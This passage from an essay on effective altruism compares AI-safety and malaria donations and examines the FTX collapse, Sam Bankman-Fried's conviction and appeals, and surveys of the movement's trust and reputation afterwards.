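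Counting future people can reverse the result again. If the donor counts 99 future people for every person now alive, the two lower figures rise from 240 to 24,000, and AI safety comes out ahead in every column. The critic's claim about longtermism therefore holds for a donor with pessimistic assumptions, who must count future people to prefer AI safety. But if the work is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it by the same amount, the expected benefit is zero, however many future people the donor counts.

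The donations also differ in certainty, which the averages don't show. The malaria donation will very probably save at least several hundred people. The AI donation, even in the favourable column, has a 99.9997% chance of making no difference to whether humanity survives. Philosophers call the willingness to give up a sure benefit for a tiny chance of a vast one "fanaticism", and many people consider it a sign that a calculation has gone wrong. A donor who ignored all chances below one in a million would still accept the favourable case, at 3 in a million, but would reject the other two, at 3 in 100 million, no matter how many future people were at stake.

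Such a cut-off is awkward because the answer depends on whether one applies it to a whole programme or to each donation. In the favourable case, the $1 billion programme has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing extinction, which few people would call negligible, but the chance that any single donation to it does so is close to the cut-off. It seems more sensible to judge the programme as a whole. Fanaticism is then mainly a problem for people who think both that the risk is small or hard to reduce and that counting future people makes up for this.

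### Whether short timelines undercut other causes

Some effective altruists argue that a malaria net is worth much less than it appears if AI might kill everyone within a few years. A net lasts only about three years, so it will probably protect people from malaria before any such catastrophe. But most of the people it saves are young children, and the usual calculation of the benefit assumes that they will live full lives.

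The objection is correct, but its effect is limited. If there is a 20% chance that everyone dies soon, the value of saving a child falls by at most a fifth, so the 1,000 lives in the calculation are still worth at least 800. That does not change the result in any column. The objection should make malaria work seem nearly worthless only to someone who thinks a catastrophe is close to certain. Promises that take effect later, such as a food company's pledge to stop buying eggs from caged hens, lose more value if the company has many years to comply.

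If advanced AI quickly ended extreme poverty, programmes intended to raise incomes decades from now would achieve little, but saving a child's life would become more valuable because the child would have to survive until then to benefit. Malaria still kills around 600,000 people a year, according to GiveWell, and about 70% of them are African children under five.

Short timelines also affect how people should work on AI. MacAskill considered a 20-year-old student who joins a university group and needs about three years to start contributing to AI safety. Someone who joined in 2025 would start contributing in 2028 at the earliest, which would be too late if AGI had arrived by then. This is a reason to send experienced people into urgent safety work now and to point students towards problems that will still matter after AGI arrives.

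## The FTX collapse and what it did to trust

In 2022, longtermist work began to receive large-scale funding from a fortune made at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried. FTX collapsed that November, leaving its customers, investors and lenders short more than $11 billion, and people in effective altruism began arguing about how much they themselves were to blame. The reactions below come from the EA Forum and Twitter, not from r/EffectiveAltruism, and the figures come from surveys and statistics on the wider movement.

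### The fraud and the court case

Bankman-Fried had been a trader at the firm Jane Street before he co-founded another trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2017. He later co-founded FTX, where customers deposited money to trade cryptocurrencies. FTX was supposed to keep those deposits safe, but Alameda used them.

Caroline Ellison, Alameda's former chief executive, admitted her part in the fraud and testified against Sam Bankman-Fried under a cooperation agreement. According to the Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive's *Caroline Ellison Testimony & Transcripts*, she said Alameda obtained about $14 billion in customer assets and later repaid some of it. Alameda used the money for trading, investments, political donations, loans to insiders and repayments to lenders. She also testified that Bankman-Fried chose a version of Alameda's balance sheet that hid roughly $10 billion borrowed from customers.

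The defence argued that Sam Bankman-Fried had acted in good faith while two legitimate businesses failed in a market downturn. On 2 November 2023, a jury convicted him on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and on 28 March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders, as Neumeister (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*.

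On appeal, Bankman-Fried argued that Kaplan had wrongly excluded evidence that his investments were sound and that everyone would eventually have got their money back. Some of the investments did turn out well. FTX had bought a stake in the AI company Anthropic, and Molly White, who writes a newsletter on the crypto industry, notes that the stake later paid for a substantial part of the customers' compensation.

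On 12 June 2026, a federal appeals court upheld Sam Bankman-Fried's conviction. The judges reasoned that he defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money" (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court*, 2026).

In April 2026, Kaplan rejected a request for a new trial that Bankman-Fried had made without a lawyer, according to Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026). In June, he was seeking a pardon from Trump, according to AFP's *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried seeking Trump pardon* (2026). In September, he asked the US Supreme Court to review both his conviction and an order to forfeit $11 billion. Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction* describes the petition, in which he calls the forfeiture a "crushing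 fine". The petition was still pending on 23 October, and the government's response was due in mid-November, according to YesPress' *Sam Bankman-Fried and the price of being believed* (2026).

### His ties to the movement

Bankman-Fried was effective altruism's most prominent example of earning to give. According to a profile published by Sequoia, an FTX investor, MacAskill persuaded him to choose that path. After Bankman-Fried left Jane Street, MacAskill offered him a job at CEA. Tara Mac Aulay, then CEA's president, left to co-found Alameda with him.

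By 2022 he and other FTX executives were financing the FTX Future Fund, which made grants for longtermist projects. MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to it. Its team resigned in November, as FTX was failing. The five signatories of the resignation statement, including Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and MacAskill, wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses funding it. They expected the fund to be unable to honour many grants it had promised. Some people had given up jobs or made plans because they expected that money.

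### Did he betray the movement's principles?

MacAskill responded on Twitter and then, on 12 November, on the EA Forum. He said he wasn't yet certain of the facts, but that if FTX's leaders had deceived people and misused their deposits, they had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". He cited passages written before the collapse, from his own book on longtermism, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and CEA's guiding principles, as evidence that the community's principles weren't new. Robert Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, was blunter and said he was appalled. He thought no plausible ethics permits someone to lose money trading and then gamble with other people's money in the hope of winning it back.

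The passages MacAskill cited are good evidence of what the movement officially taught, but not of what its members absorbed. One commenter on Wiblin's statement thought that most people heed the warnings against doing wrong for a good cause, but that those who make enormous fortunes are unusual. They tend to be the least afraid of risk, and may also be the least inclined to listen to warnings. A movement that encourages people to get very rich for charity could therefore end up relying on the people least likely to heed its warnings.

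MacAskill also treated betrayal as only part of the answer. Some of FTX's good reputation came from its association with ideas he had spent his career promoting, and he wrote that he was ashamed if this had "laundered fraud". He had earlier considered worries about people misusing the movement's ideas speculative, but now thought he had probably been wrong.

### Did its reasoning help cause the fraud?

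The case against the movement's ideas starts with the difference between spending money on oneself and giving it away. A second billion dollars adds little to a billionaire's comfort, but giving it away may save almost as many lives as giving away the first. A donor therefore has less reason than other rich people to avoid risk, and some effective altruists concluded that donors should take very large risks whenever the average result is good. Bankman-Fried was clearly willing to take such risks. A former Alameda employee recalled him saying in public that he had bet the whole company on FTX, even though he thought the bet had less than a 20% chance of paying off.

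Another commenter pointed out that this reasoning wrongly assumes the worst outcome is zero. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bet has a 20% chance of winning $10 billion for charity and an 80% chance of losing the $1 billion the donor puts in. On average it gains $1.2 billion. If the donor secretly stakes $8 billion of customers' money instead, the same bet loses $4.4 billion on average, before counting the damage to the causes the donor supports. Someone who cared only about consequences, and counted all of them, would turn down the second bet.

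That is a better defense of the theory than of the people who use it. Someone in trouble who is convinced of their own good intentions may well overestimate the chance of winning and fail to count the harm to victims. A critic with a doctorate in social science cited moral licensing, the finding that people who feel sure they are good can become more willing to behave badly.

The main reply is that this kind of fraud doesn't require a philosophy, since traders who had never heard of utilitarianism have also hidden their losses and doubled down, often because they couldn't face the humiliation. A former colleague who had clashed badly with Bankman-Fried did not blame effective altruism for his character. The colleague wrote that Bankman-Fried had always seemed more interested in power than in doing good, but that readers should give this impression hardly any weight.

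Risk-taking and dishonesty are also separate faults. The anonymous EA Forum post *To what extent and how did EA indirectly contribute to financial crime*, drafted in November 2022 and published after the sentencing, argues that the crucial issue was the crime, not the risky bets or the bankruptcy. The appeal court's ruling is consistent with this, since even a cautious investment of stolen deposits would have been fraud.

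The verdict establishes what Bankman-Fried did, but the jury didn't have to decide how he justified it to himself. The best evidence of that would be messages or testimony from the time he first used customers' money. If he appealed to the good his donations would do, the movement's reasoning at least gave him an excuse. It probably mattered less if he talked only about saving the company. It would also help to know whether he already thought this way before he met MacAskill, since one participant in the discussion suggested he was brought up on consequentialist ideas. A single case can't show whether effective altruists who earn to give commit fraud more often than other financiers.

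### Did its leaders ignore warnings?

Many of Alameda's early staff fell out with Bankman-Fried and left together in 2018. In a Twitter thread discussed under the resignation statement, Kerry Vaughan, who had friends among them, listed their complaints: extreme risks, large losses, poor controls over the movement of money, and no proper separation between investors' funds and the firm's own. Bankman-Fried had also registered Alameda in his name alone, although his co-founders had expected to share it.

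Two people who had worked there confirmed parts of this and disagreed about others. One thought the complaint about risk was the most accurate and saw "no elaborate conspiracy". The other thought Vaughan had overstated some things but not got them fundamentally wrong. This person recalled that Alameda had earned $10–30 million from a difference between cryptocurrency prices in Japan and elsewhere, then lost nearly all of it through bad trades and mismanagement. Mac Aulay's husband wrote that she and others had left at least partly over concerns about Bankman-Fried's business ethics.

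It is harder to establish how far the warnings spread. The second former employee remembered telling a handful of people that Bankman-Fried belonged in jail. The employee had also heard that others spoke to the movement's leaders, but was not present when they did. Another commenter had asked some of those leaders about Bankman-Fried in 2021. The leaders said the break-up had been hard and that the people who left felt cheated, but did not mention broken agreements or weak financial controls.

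A third commenter, from an organisation called Lightcone, had heard much worse: almost everyone they spoke to had said to assume that Bankman-Fried lied far more than most people. These people seemed afraid that he would retaliate and always asked for confidentiality, but none of them expected large-scale fraud. The commenter also knew that stories about his frugal life, with a Corolla and a bean bag for a bed, were misleading, because he lived in one of the most expensive properties in the Bahamas. Lightcone still took Future Fund money. The commenter thought it acceptable to take openly given money from people of bad character, and preferred that other funders keep theirs for better uses.

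Defenders point out that professional investors and traders missed the fraud too, though they could have made or saved fortunes by spotting it. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks MacAskill should have known about the deposits, but a weaker one to the charge that the movement promoted Sam Bankman-Fried when several of its members considered him a liar. The investors knew more about finance, but the movement included former colleagues who knew him, and it could have decided against holding him up as a model without predicting a crime.

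The Lightcone commenter suspected that the people who heard the warnings about Bankman-Fried were mostly not the people who promoted him, and that the promotion came largely from 80,000 Hours and others in Britain. If so, the failure was in how information was shared, and fear and confidentiality explain much of it. If the same leaders heard detailed warnings and kept praising him, the charge is much more serious. Because recollections from the week of the collapse can't show which happened, finding out would take dated records of who was told what and what they did next. One proposal in the discussion, that organisations publicly state their reservations about a donor when they accept the money, would help in either case.

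### Trust inside the movement

In December 2022, Rethink Priorities and CEA asked people in the movement how the crisis had affected their views. *FTX Community Response Survey Results* (Sleegers and Moss, 2023) reports that average satisfaction with the community was 0.54 points lower on a ten-point scale than respondents remembered it being at the start of November, and that the median fell from 8 to 7. Around half had concerns about the movement's central organisations, leaders or norms. Most respondents still trusted its organisations, but more than 30% had substantially lost trust in its public figures or leaders.

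The drop of half a point sounds small partly because most people's scores did not change. Of the 951 who gave both a before and an after score, 53% reported no difference, 43% a fall and 4% a rise. If those answers produced the average, the scores that fell must have dropped by at least 1.3 points on average. Another commenter argued that scales like this rarely produce averages below 7, because very unhappy people leave and stop answering surveys. That would make half a point a large part of the usable range. Such departures also mean that the people who lost the most trust were probably missing from the sample, a problem raised in the comments on *FTX Community Response Survey Results*.

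The "before" scores depend on respondents' memory, which a later survey gives some reason to distrust. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* reports that in late 2023, respondents recalled their satisfaction just after the collapse as 6.9, although the score recorded at the time was 7.4. Satisfaction had recovered by 0.27 points from the remembered score, which would still leave it below the recorded one. Sleegers and Moss also found a fall in 2022 without relying on memory. The movement's annual survey had opened before the crisis, so they could compare answers by date.

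### What outsiders noticed

In *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023), Ben West, then at CEA, collected surveys of several groups and concluded that the collapse had not changed feelings about effective altruism very much overall. One was a May 2023 poll of people who ran university groups. Asked how worried they were about their group's image on campus, they averaged 3.8 out of 10. Only two mentioned FTX, and both said they had seen no effect.

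The collapse could hardly have reduced the general public's trust in effective altruism much, because few people had heard of the movement. Rethink Priorities surveyed 6,130 US adults in April 2022, seven months before the collapse, and weighted the answers to match the population. It found that 6.7% had heard of effective altruism by a permissive standard, and 2.6% by a stricter one that required a better explanation of the term. Even the lower figure may be too high, since people tend to claim familiarity with things they don't know.

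The association with FTX is more common among people who know the movement. A commenter on *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* pointed out that in a Rethink Priorities survey, 18 respondents alluded to FTX or Bankman-Fried, unprompted, when asked about effective altruism. They were 1.1% of the whole sample but about 8% of the 233 who had encountered the movement, and the second figure is the one that matters for its reputation.

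Journalists have remembered the collapse longer than the general public has. On 5 December 2026, *Fortune* used a photograph of Bankman-Fried to illustrate an attack on the movement by Elizabeth Scharpf, an economist who founded a health organisation. In *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, Scharpf (2026) makes much the same accusation that MacAskill feared in 2022.

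### Why falling attention is weak evidence

In August 2023, CEA compiled growth figures for 14 projects in and around the movement, with projections for the rest of the year. Measures of first contact with effective altruism, such as newsletter subscriptions and website visits, were on course to grow by about 30% in 2023, compared with 73% in 2022. Some were falling, including Google searches for effective altruism, which were down 21%, and views of its Wikipedia page, which were down 27%.

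Before these falls, searches had risen by 186% in 2022 and Wikipedia views by 231%, so both were still more than twice their 2021 level after the decline. MacAskill's book and FTX each caused part of the spike. The movement's homepage had 90,000 views in November 2022, the month of the collapse, and 37,000 the following February. Many of the November visitors presumably wanted to know what movement Bankman-Fried had belonged to. Most of them had never trusted it, so the drop in views when they stopped looking doesn't show a loss of trust.

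The 30% growth is not proof of health either, because yearly totals can hide a decline, as one reader of the figures explained. If a newsletter gains readers throughout 2022 and then slowly loses them in 2023, its average for 2023 may still be higher.

Commitments are better evidence, because people are unlikely to make them out of curiosity. Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, was on course for 44% fewer new pledges in 2023 than in 2022. Pledges had risen 22% in 2022, but the 2023 total would still be about a third below 2021, so the end of a spike can't explain the whole fall. Lost trust might explain it, but so might a weaker economy or less recruiting. Small donors, however, were on course to give 24% more than in 2022, although there were about 4% fewer of them.
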